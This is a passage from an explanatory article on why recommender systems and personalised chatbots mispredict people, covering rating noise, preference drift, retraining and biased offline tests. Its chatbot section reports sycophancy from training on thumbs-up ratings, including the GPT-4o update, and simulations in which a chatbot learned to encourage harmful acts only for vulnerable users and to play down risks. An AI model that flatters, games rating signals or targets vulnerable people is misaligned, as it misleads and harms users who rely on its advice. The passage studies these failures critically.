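Here *σ* measures how much a person's rating of an item varies between occasions, and Δ is the gap between the prediction and the person's average rating. Even a system that predicted everyone's average exactly would have an error of about *σ*, which researchers call the magic barrier. As predictions get closer to those averages, further improvements show up less in the error. If *σ* is 0.6 stars for everyone, halving Δ from 1 star to 0.5 lowers the typical error from 1.17 to 0.78, but halving it again, to 0.25, lowers the error only to 0.65.

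*Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (Jasberg, 2017) applied this reasoning to the competition's leaderboard. Netflix had not asked anyone to rate a film twice, so the paper used noise estimates from elsewhere, including the trailer experiment. It suggested that the systems in third and fourth place would swap places in about a quarter of repeat evaluations, and that those in ninth to twelfth place were nearly indistinguishable. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the calculation treats the noise in two systems' scores as independent. Both systems predicted the same ratings, so an odd rating would usually have worsened both scores. The floor doesn't depend on that assumption.

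### The most a perfect model could achieve

The same limit applies to correlations. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's responses that is stable. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the next, we can estimate reliability by correlating two rounds of responses from the same people. A predictor has no information about the noise, so it can match only the stable part:

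correlation with the response = correlation with the stable part × √reliability

The correlation between a model's predictions and the stable part of a person's response can't exceed 1, so their correlation with the response itself can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If the reliability is 0.6, no model can explain more than 60% of the variation or reach a correlation above about 0.77, so a correlation of 0.7 would be close to the maximum.

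Averaging raises the ceiling because noise partly cancels out. If one response has a reliability of 0.6, the average of three has a reliability of 0.82 and a ceiling of 0.90. A service can therefore predict someone's enjoyment of a month of viewing more accurately than their enjoyment of tonight's film, as long as nothing else changes.

*TasteBench* (2026), a test of models that predict how people judge foods, shows why the ceiling matters when interpreting a score. The best model put 66% of pairs of products in the same order as a tasting panel did. That is only moderately better than guessing, but the median human taster managed 65%, and the researchers estimate the ceiling at about 82.5%, based on how well two halves of the panel agree. These figures concern the panel's average opinion, which is more stable than any one taster's.

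Noise can also look like personal taste. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) includes a reanalysis of 55 people's ratings of how pleasant 480 molecules smelled. Removing each person's average and each molecule's average left 68% of the variation. When people smelled the same molecule again, this remaining part of their ratings correlated at only 0.31 with the first time. By that measure, repeatable personal taste accounts for about 0.31 × 68% = 21% of all the variation.

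Personalised models barely improved on predicting the average for everyone, even with 200 ratings from the person. Noise can't be the only reason, because a reliability of 0.31 still allows a correlation of up to 0.56. Other people's ratings may contain little information about this kind of taste, or 55 people may be too few to find it.

The formula can also set the ceiling too low or too high. If someone enjoys everything more on Friday nights, a retest on a random day will count that difference as noise, but a system that takes the day of the week into account can predict it. If people remember their first answers and repeat them, their responses will look more reliable than they are.

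### What a replay reveals

Few people rate anything twice, but many play the same song repeatedly. Music services commonly treat each extra play as stronger evidence that the person likes the song. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, using about 11 million interactions between 40,600 users and 12,500 tracks on the streaming service Deezer. They counted at least 30 seconds of listening as a play and anything shorter as a skip. They then estimated how likely people were to play a track again after a given number of plays. Each estimate started at 50%, as in the earlier cookery and football example, and they adjusted it using the record of plays and skips.

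This chance rose until people had played a track about ten times, then fell. It also peaked about 24 hours after the last play, probably because of daily routines.

This complicates the models in which exposure always strengthens interest. In these data, familiarity seems to increase interest at first and boredom seems to reduce it later, so a skip after thirty plays may reflect a real change in what the person wants to hear rather than noise. But people chose what to replay, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of exposure.

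The researchers used the estimates as weights in matrix factorisation. A play counted for more if people usually played a track through after the same number of earlier plays and a similar gap. Compared with the best standard weights, this slightly raised the share of users' new songs that appeared in the top ten recommendations, from 2.39% to 2.47% on Deezer and from 3.43% to 3.51% on Last.fm. Half of all user–track pairs in the training data had only one play, so there was often no repetition to learn from. The weights also apply a between-person pattern to individuals. Because they come from average behaviour, someone who really does want to hear one song fifty times would look unreliable.

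### How quickly a recommender goes stale

Researchers can measure how long a model's predictions stay accurate by training it on data up to a certain date and then not updating it. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes such a test at Spotify, with about 10,000 users and 10 million songs and podcasts. A sequence model that predicts the next item a person will play was trained on data from 2015 to the end of 2021. The table shows its later scores relative to its initial score, which is set to 1.

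| Period tested | Next item among the top 50 | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| One month | 0.922 | 0.921 |
| One year | 0.893 | 0.882 |
| Three years | 0.630 | 0.689 |

The ranking score also rises when the model places the right item higher in the list. Both measures fell by about 8% within a month and by roughly a third over three years. The training data ended just after Christmas, so part of the early drop may be seasonal. A test with several cut-off dates would better estimate the usual rate of decline. The scores are relative, so they don't show how accurate the model was to begin with.

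The researchers mention seasons, new releases, different listening situations and changing tastes as possible causes of the fall in accuracy, but the scores don't separate their effects. A model trained in 2021 has no data on songs released in 2024, so its score would fall even if nobody's taste changed. Testing it only on older songs and on people already in the training data would remove much of this effect. If accuracy still fell, changes in people's tastes or circumstances would be a more likely explanation.

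We might expect predictions to be worst for the people who change most. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) compared 99,355 Amazon shoppers who had bought electronics, clothes, shoes or jewellery. Each shopper's drift score combined how much their mix of product categories changed from one active month to the next, how much their average rating varied, and how many of their products were new to them. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which a model ranked the right product in the top ten of 1,000.

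| Model | Low drift | Medium drift | High drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 8.0% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| DuoRec | 4.9% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| UniSRec | 12.9% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| MEMOIR | 12.4% | 9.7% | 10.8% |

SASRec and DuoRec, which learn only from which products people buy, did better for shoppers with more drift. UniSRec and MEMOIR, which also use text about the products, did best for those with the least drift and worst for those in the middle. Accuracy therefore doesn't simply fall as drift rises.

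The drift score may be a poor measure of changing tastes, however. Bae concludes that changes in preference are pervasive, partly because 92% of the products in a typical month were ones the shopper had never bought before. But people who buy headphones rarely need the same pair again next month. Suppose a shopper buys one product a month, chosen at random from ten categories they like equally. Their category will change in nine months out of ten, giving them a high drift score even though their tastes never change. To show a change in preference, the score would have to be higher than expected for someone with fixed tastes and the same number of purchases.

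### Predicting one person's mood

Mood studies can test more directly whether a model of a person lasts, because researchers ask the same people similar questions for months. Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, followed 183 students with symptoms of depression for up to 40 weeks. The students' phones recorded movement, screen use, calls and messages, and they took a depression test about every ten days. The researchers trained a separate model for each student on the first 70% of that student's scores and tested it on the rest.

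These models explained 84% of the variation in the scores one week after the training data ended and 73% at four weeks. After that, accuracy fell below 70%.

The accuracy is high partly because of the choice of target. The researchers drew a smooth curve through each student's test scores and had the models predict the curve, which can't change much from one week to the next. Over the whole test period, the models explained 66% of the variation in this target, but only 37% when the target was the student's latest score, held constant until the next test.

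Another part of the accuracy comes from knowing each student's usual level. A single model for everyone explained less than 5% of the variation. Giving each student their own offset raised this to between 30% and 46%, depending on the target. Phone data raised the explained variation by only about 7% over a personal baseline that used just the student's usual level and the date, although it cut the average percentage error by about two thirds.

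The results also varied widely between students. Of the 143 who had enough test scores, the models predicted 113 better than chance on at least one version of the target. The models explained more than 70% of the variation for about two fifths of those 113, but the median was 47%. Students whose depression level differed more between the training and test periods were harder to predict, as we would expect if the models were going out of date. Students whose mood varied most were also hard to predict, but phone data improved the predictions most for them.

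The same behaviour often meant different things for different students. Visiting a more varied set of places correlated with worse depression for one student (0.40) and milder depression for another (−0.59). A personal model can learn a student's pattern, but it relies on that pattern staying the same. If someone who used to go out when they felt well starts going out to escape a difficult flatmate, the model will wrongly treat going out as a sign that they feel well.

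*Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test with 15 adults who had recurrent depression. Participants rated two symptoms every evening for up to a year, giving a daily score from 0 to 20. Eleven people provided enough data. The researchers repeatedly trained each person's model on at least 60 days of data and tested it on up to 30 days that followed. They compared it with a simple baseline, the person's average score during the training period.

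Linear models beat this baseline for eight of the eleven people, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, beat it for a slightly different eight. Neither beat it for the other two people. Where the linear models did better than the baseline, they reduced the average error by 0.05 to 1.23 points. An improvement of 0.05 points on a 20-point scale has no practical value, even if it is statistically reliable. No model met the accuracy thresholds that the researchers had set in advance, so they instead tested whether each model beat the baseline.

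Even that test may overstate how much the phone and watch data help. The models' inputs also included the date and how long the person had been in the study, which the baseline didn't use. The largest improvement was for someone whose training average was a very poor guide to the following weeks, probably because their symptoms had shifted. A model could do much better than the baseline in that case just by following the trend. A person's average over the previous week would be a better baseline, because it would adapt to such a shift without any sensor data.

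### The same person in a different shop

Someone's behaviour can also change with the setting while their tastes stay the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Feder, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person looking at a vintage coat online. They can't check when it was made, so they guess, and their guess depends on how much they trust the shop. They might buy the coat from one shop and refuse a coat with the same photo and description at another. A model trained on purchases at the trusted shop would learn that this person buys coats that look vintage, and would be wrong about them at shops they trust less.

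A similar error can arise when the catalogue changes. Feder and colleagues describe a streaming service where people seem to choose films by genre but actually care about production quality. In an invented example, someone finishes 90% of well-made films and 20% of badly made ones, whatever the genre.

| Genre | Well made, old catalogue | Finished | Well made, new catalogue | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
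| Drama | 80% | 76% | 20% | 34% |
| Comedy | 20% | 34% | 80% | 76% |

A model that learned from the old catalogue would recommend dramas. Its predictions would be accurate for years, then fail as soon as the service bought cheap dramas and good comedies.

Feder and colleagues propose training on data from several settings, such as different years or shops, and penalising a model if its internal representation of the data differs between them. This pushes the model towards patterns that hold everywhere. The right penalty depends on how people interpret what they see. Some users are "believers", who assume that a recommendation follows from an item's qualities. Others are "skeptics", who suspect that the platform picks which details to show so that they fit its recommendation. The researchers tested the method on invented data in which a misleading pattern helped in the training settings and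 failed in a new one. These are the results for skeptics:

| Training | Accuracy, familiar settings | Accuracy, new setting |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78.0% | 50.0% |
| Penalty, data from skeptics | 71.1% | 75.6% |
| Penalty, data from both types | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| Penalty, data from believers | 69.8% | 52.5% |

Without the penalty, the model was the most accurate in familiar settings but no better than chance in the new one. The penalty nearly eliminated this failure, but only when the model learned from the right type of user. A platform would therefore have to find out how each user reasons, probably by experiment, although even a rough classification helped in the study.

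They also tested the method on real beer reviews and pictures of clothes, but they simulated how people's choices depended on those reviews and pictures. In the beer test, the method did best when fashions changed sharply but not in the two years that most resembled the training data. These tests show that a model can predict well for the wrong reason and that training across settings can help, but not how often real recommenders fail this way.

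### What retraining can repair

Companies deal with most of these changes by retraining their models on newer data. In the Spotify study, the researchers updated the model every six months. Retraining on a random fifth of the new data gave 38% of the accuracy gained by retraining on all of it after one year, and 42% after three years. A carefully chosen fifth gave 72% and 78%. The best selection method favoured listening histories that would change the model in similar ways to histories from the latest month, while avoiding near-duplicates.

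Retraining works well for new songs and for trends that many people share. Changes in one person are harder to follow because they appear only in that person's data. Suppose a viewer's satisfaction varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 2 points, while their true average rises by 0.02 points a night. A service estimates their current average from their mean satisfaction over the most recent nights.

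| Nights averaged | Error from noise | Error from old data | Typical error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

An estimate from four nights is up to date but mostly noise, while one from 64 nights is precise but reflects an average that is out of date. For someone whose average stayed the same, 64 nights would be the best of the three windows, so no single window suits everyone. Sequence models partly avoid this problem by using a person's latest actions without retraining, and YouTube's suggestions adapted to the bots' new viewing within about 30 videos. But a model that reacts quickly to a real change will also react quickly to an unusual evening.

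Retraining can't reduce error below the minimum set by noise, and it doesn't help much when a person alternates between settings. If someone listens alone on weekdays and with friends at weekends, a model that relies on the last two days will be wrong every Monday and every Saturday. In the example of dramas and comedies, retraining would correct the recommendations, but only after the person had abandoned several bad dramas. The new model would still rely on genre, so it would fail again the next time the catalogue changed. Because the new data come from the system's own recommendations, retraining can also reinforce a feedback loop, as it did in Chaney and colleagues' simulation.

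Real changes in a person usually affect only some of their preferences, so discarding all the old data is wasteful. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who becomes pregnant and starts to want different things, but likes seafood as much as before. Their model divides a person's history into periods, infers hidden causes from their behaviour in each, and lets a change in one preference affect only the related items. On their data, the latest estimated preferences predicted the next period better than an average over all the periods. Relying on the latest estimate assumes that the next period will resemble the last, which is least likely just after a major event.

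The model also has to infer the event from the behaviour that the event would explain. Someone who starts buying baby clothes may be expecting a child or buying a present for a friend, and the first few purchases could be identical. Later purchases would help distinguish the two, but the system may recommend prams for weeks before then. Asking the person would be quicker, but the answer can also go out of date, as a chatbot's stored notes can.

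## Do personalised chatbots fail in the same ways?

People can tell a chatbot things that a video feed has to infer. Someone who has gone off jazz, or who is buying baby clothes for a friend, can say so. But companies also train chatbots on users' reactions, and this can produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

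Users' data can affect a chatbot's replies in two ways. A company can train its shared model on ratings from many users, which changes the replies everyone gets. The software can also add one person's stored notes or past conversations to the prompt, which changes only that person's replies. Deleting those notes or conversations doesn't undo the effects of training on ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

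On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality couldn't suit them all.

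OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of how this could happen, someone asks whether to quit their job tomorrow and open a café without any savings. The total reward is a weighted average of the primary reward and the chance of a thumbs-up.

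| Reply | Primary reward | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total, 20% weight on thumbs | Total, 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The primary signal always scores the candid reply higher, but once thumbs ratings make up more than 40% of the total score, training favours the flattering reply. X's feed is similarly sensitive to how it weights likes, replies and reports.

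The update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to some users in a small A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, and on Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about a day.

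There is little doubt about what happened, since OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate its own mistake. The cause is less certain because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a test that removed only the thumbs signal and kept the other changes.

The episode also complicates the case for asking people what they want. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement of one reply, so it's closer to a stated preference than watch time is. But people usually give it just after reading the reply, before they have acted on any advice in it. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

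### Do people prefer flattering replies?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training a model on people's ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) makes it more sycophantic when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. Suppose a model writes 100 replies to a question that rests on a mistake, and 30 of them go along with the mistake. Training towards the top scores will raise that share if 5 of the 10 highest-scoring replies are sycophantic, and lower it if only 2 are. Sycophancy can therefore increase even if raters dislike most of the sycophantic replies.

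Real ratings meet this condition less clearly than people often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between chatbot replies. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points for paid crowdworkers, 8.6 for users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on replies, and 1.5 for annotators recruited across five countries. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

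This weakens the simple explanation that models flatter because people reward flattery. Thumbs-up buttons may still reward it, though. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the international annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Of the three groups, the voters are probably the most like ordinary people rating their own conversations.

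A shared model can also become more sycophantic without any user ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to sound warmer had error rates 7.6 percentage points higher on ordinary questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a belief.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect when they trained a model on scores from an automated grader. Another model wrote the grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and the instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid correcting a mistaken user. The trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies when the instructions emphasised such values, compared with 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite values. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows one way sycophancy could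 arise, but not how large the effect usually is.

### Learning whom to encourage

A shared model can learn during training to treat people differently if their messages reveal what sort of person is writing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, generated more conversations with simulated users, and repeated the cycle.

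In one set of conversations, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. In a more realistic version, only some users rewarded encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users belonged to this vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage them and gave the others sensible advice.

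To see why such a small group can matter, suppose vulnerable users rate harmful encouragement 1 and sensible advice 0.3, while everyone else rates the encouragement 0 and the advice 0.8.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.020 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 0.804 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the chatbot's ratings, but encouraging only the vulnerable users gains it slightly better ratings without losing any from other users, if the chatbot can identify them. In the experiment, it could do so even when their descriptions didn't call them gullible.

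The simulation is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to identify and exploit a small group of users, even if the model has already had safety training. Harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models. But because the users were simulated, the results can't show how many real people reward harmful encouragement, or whether their messages identify them as clearly as the simulated users' messages did. Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated ratings don't represent real users in general, but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority behaves this way.

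Later evidence supports parts of this. The GPT-4o episode suggests that real ratings can push a widely used model towards encouraging impulsive plans, but OpenAI's accounts don't describe it singling out vulnerable people. Chatbots do respond to hints about what a user wants to hear. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without any stored profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases if the message suggested the user wasn't open to disagreement, and in 14.0% if it suggested they were. The test can't show that training on ratings caused this difference.

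### What a profile adds

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to study stored information. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten people were in the wrong, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

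Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile summarising those conversations. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
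| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A profile therefore doesn't make every model more sycophantic. Where a profile did increase sycophancy, the facts about the student may not have been the main reason. The students' gender and politics made no significant difference. Even unrelated conversations generated by another chatbot raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the student's history.

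Facts about the person mattered more when the students rated explanations of political issues. Adding the student's conversations as context brought the explanations closer to the student's own views only when the model inferred those views reasonably accurately.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a profile's content mattered, or only its presence, by also giving the models the wrong person's profile. They used 3,298 test messages, each written for a particular invented person and designed to draw inappropriate agreement from the model. Putting that person's one-paragraph profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across the 14 models, while someone else's profile made little difference. The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4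 for GPT-4o Mini.

The profile's effect on agreement weakened when other text came between the profile and the message. After a long stretch of maths and science questions, agreement was only 2.4 points above the level without context. Conversations full of personal details raised agreement by about 2 points without a profile, even when the details belonged to somebody else.

The researchers wrote each message to suit one invented person, so that person's profile may have made the mistaken claim in it seem more reasonable. Real questions won't usually fit a stored profile so neatly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often deployed chatbots behave this way.

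The resulting sycophancy is often similar across personas. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, took 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic replies and asked each one again under 20 personalisation conditions. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the personas got a sycophantic reply. For only 5.5%, a quarter or fewer did.

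Some of these questions might have drawn sycophantic replies even without a profile. In another part of the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no profile and still sided 67.5% of the time with people who were clearly at fault. The 57.8% figure shows that most of this sycophancy wasn't specific to one person, but it doesn't measure how much of it the profiles caused.

When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the replies switched to the opposite side. The two findings are compatible if a model tends to agree with almost any user and infers the user's position from the profile.

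### Memories where they don't belong

A chatbot can also use accurate memories when they aren't needed. Wang and colleagues describe a retired police officer who asked what GDP measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained it correctly, then compared it to crime statistics because of his former job. The comparison was harmless but a little odd. Another reply answered a new parent's question about balance sheets, then mentioned their anxiety and lack of sleep.

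*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests such overuse with 1,700 questions based on long conversation histories. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests, as when a keen cook asks how two web protocols differ. Others contain a mistake that a sycophantic chatbot might accept, and others check whether the chatbot keeps repeating the same memories. Across six models and four memory systems, adding memories lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

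The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores and its results on a separate test of how well it could recall facts from the conversations. Higher is better in both columns.

| Memory system | Avoiding overuse | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | Not tested |
| RAG | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MEMOS | 41.9 | 77.9 |

RAG, the simplest of these systems, looks up relevant passages from old conversations and adds them to the prompt. MemU and MEMOS, which organise the history into summaries or profiles, recalled more of it than RAG but also overused it more. Mem0 did poorly on both recall and overuse, so overuse isn't just a side effect of good recall.

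Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a chatbot without memories cannot mention them at the wrong moment. The questions containing factual mistakes allow a fairer comparison, since a chatbot can accept a mistake with or without memories. GPT-4o-mini's score on these questions fell from 81 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system.

Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems often retrieved memories when none were relevant. The models gave these memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Attention measures how heavily a model draws on each part of its input, but it's only a rough guide to what influenced the reply.

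A profile can also narrow advice, much as a feed can narrow what someone sees. Wang and colleagues listed the useful options for each invented user who asked for advice, then checked how many the chatbot mentioned. Adding the profile cut the share that GPT-5.4 mentioned from 87.4% to 34.2%, and the share fell in all 13 models they tested. The useful options left out depended partly on the user's age, gender and health. Leaving out useful options because of someone's age is hard to justify, even though a short, well-chosen list can be better than a long one.

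### Preferences that have changed

Even a relevant memory may be out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect this, using 360 simulated users with six months of conversations each. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but doesn't say that her preference has changed. Later she asks whether it's better to be respected or liked, and the model must choose the reply that suits her best from five options. One of the wrong options suits her old preference.

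The benchmark has 4,245 questions, and 59% of them involve a preference that has changed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall that low because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

They also gave two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences, with different amounts of help.

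| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Its own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

The models did no better when they got only the relevant conversations, so finding those wasn't the main difficulty. They did worse with their own notes, even though the researchers had told them to record any preference that had changed. One sentence from the user helped a good deal, but GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong.

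The 25 models scored low in the main test partly because they tended to choose outdated preferences, but also because they were bad at working out what someone wanted in the first place. They averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% even on unchanged ones. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly.

It would also be a mistake to assume that every major event changes a person. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated the same preferences again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may be noise, as in the repeated ratings of film trailers. After most events, an assistant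 that discarded the old preferences would do worse than one that kept them.

### How far the comparison with feeds goes

The parallel with recommenders is closest when a company trains a shared chatbot model on ratings. Williams and colleagues note that both kinds of system can learn from repeated rounds of real use or from simulated users. Either way, the system gets better at earning a signal that may differ from what people would endorse on reflection. A chatbot may be able to exploit that difference more precisely than a feed, because it can write a new reply to suit one person's hopes instead of choosing from existing posts.

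The feedback loop is a weaker parallel between feeds and chatbots. A feed can stay wrong about someone because it gets no reaction to the videos it doesn't show. A profile can make a chatbot more agreeable on the first question, before any loop forms. A loop could still develop if the chatbot agrees that someone's colleagues are plotting against them, saves this as a fact, and relies on it the following week. The profile tests described here can't detect such a loop, because they measure replies to fixed profiles and histories.

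There is also less evidence that chatbots learn to change people to get better ratings later, as a recommender with a long planning horizon could. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users who took a harmful action enjoyed it and then gave better ratings, and the chatbot learned to play down the risks. But the researchers acknowledge this set-up was unrealistic. When they trained the chatbot over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

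The biggest difference is that field experiments have measured how feeds affect people, while the chatbot studies here mostly measure what models write. A company could test how a chatbot's memory affects users by switching it on for a random half of new users and, some months later, comparing the decisions each group had made and whether they regretted them.

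## Why do standard tests miss these failures?

Developers usually score a new model on logged data first (offline evaluation). If it does well, they compare it with the current model on live users for a week or more. Outsiders can't access the live system, so they audit what it shows users. A system can pass all three tests while failing in the ways described so far.

### Logs that favour the old system

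In offline evaluation, developers hide some of the recorded reactions, train a model on the rest, and check how high it ranks the hidden items that people liked. This measures how well the model predicts reactions to items an earlier system showed. Recommending other items does little to raise the model's score, because hardly anyone had the chance to react to them.

In a hypothetical example, two models each make 2,000 recommendations, half for items the old system often showed and half for items it rarely showed. Developers can score a recommendation only if the old system's log contains the user's reaction to that item. Model A resembles the old system, so the log covers most of its recommendations for often-shown items.

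| Items | Model A: liked, out of those scored | Model B: liked, out of those scored |
|---|---|---|
| Often shown | 630 of 900 (70%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Rarely shown | 30 of 100 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| **All** | **660 of 1,000 (66%)** | **240 of 400 (60%)** |

Model B does better than Model A in both groups but worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because often-shown items get more likes whichever model picks them, and they make up 90% of A's scored recommendations but only half of B's. If people liked the unscored recommendations in each group at the same rate as the scored ones, they would like 50% of everything A recommended and 60% of everything B recommended.

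Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, found a milder version in real data. They compared two matrix factorisation methods, BPR and WMF, on film ratings from the website MovieLens, using a ranking score from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for the test | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| 3,445 less popular films (99% of ratings) | 0.339 | 0.350 |
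| The 4 most popular films (1% of ratings) | 0.695 | 0.418 |

BPR won overall because of four films. It also won in one of the two groups, so the reversal is only partial, and the numbers alone don't show which model is better. To find out, the researchers used data from Yahoo's music service, where 5,400 users had also rated ten songs chosen at random. BPR narrowly beat ordinary matrix factorisation on the usual logs (0.270 against 0.266) and narrowly lost on the random songs (0.169 against 0.172).

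Jadidinejad and colleagues then ranked 104 models by both methods. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings agreed at 0.62 for the songs and only 0.20 for a small dataset about coats. Scoring popular and less popular items separately, then weighting each group by its share of the ratings, raised the agreement to 0.71 and 0.28. The logs didn't record how often each item was shown, so the researchers inferred it from how many ratings the item had. Some of the items they counted as often shown may instead be ones that people looked for.

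A platform can avoid this guesswork by showing users a few items at random and keeping their reactions for testing, though users will then see some poor recommendations.

Offline scores can still be useful. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments and found that the ones with better offline scores generally did better with simulated users. Skewing the logs towards highly rated items barely changed how the recommenders ranked against each other. But no earlier recommender had chosen the items in those logs, so the simulation doesn't rule out the problem with the four films.

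The offline scores also didn't reveal a shift in preferences. In one environment, seeing a topic increased people's interest in it. A recommender that showed everyone the most popular items scored about as badly offline as random guessing, but once it was running, it raised average interest in two topics from about 3 to above 4.5 on a five-point scale, and its ratings rose as a result. The offline test couldn't detect this shift because it used reactions from before the recommender had influenced anyone. In a live test based only on ratings, the shift would have looked like an improvement.

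### Training on the future

Many offline tests let a model learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. A random split can put someone's 2019 ratings in the training data and their 2016 ratings in the test set. Another common method, leave-one-out, hides each person's last action and trains on everything else. This keeps each person's actions in order, but the training data still include what other people did after the hidden action. A model tested on a purchase from 2020 might therefore recommend a phone released in 2021.

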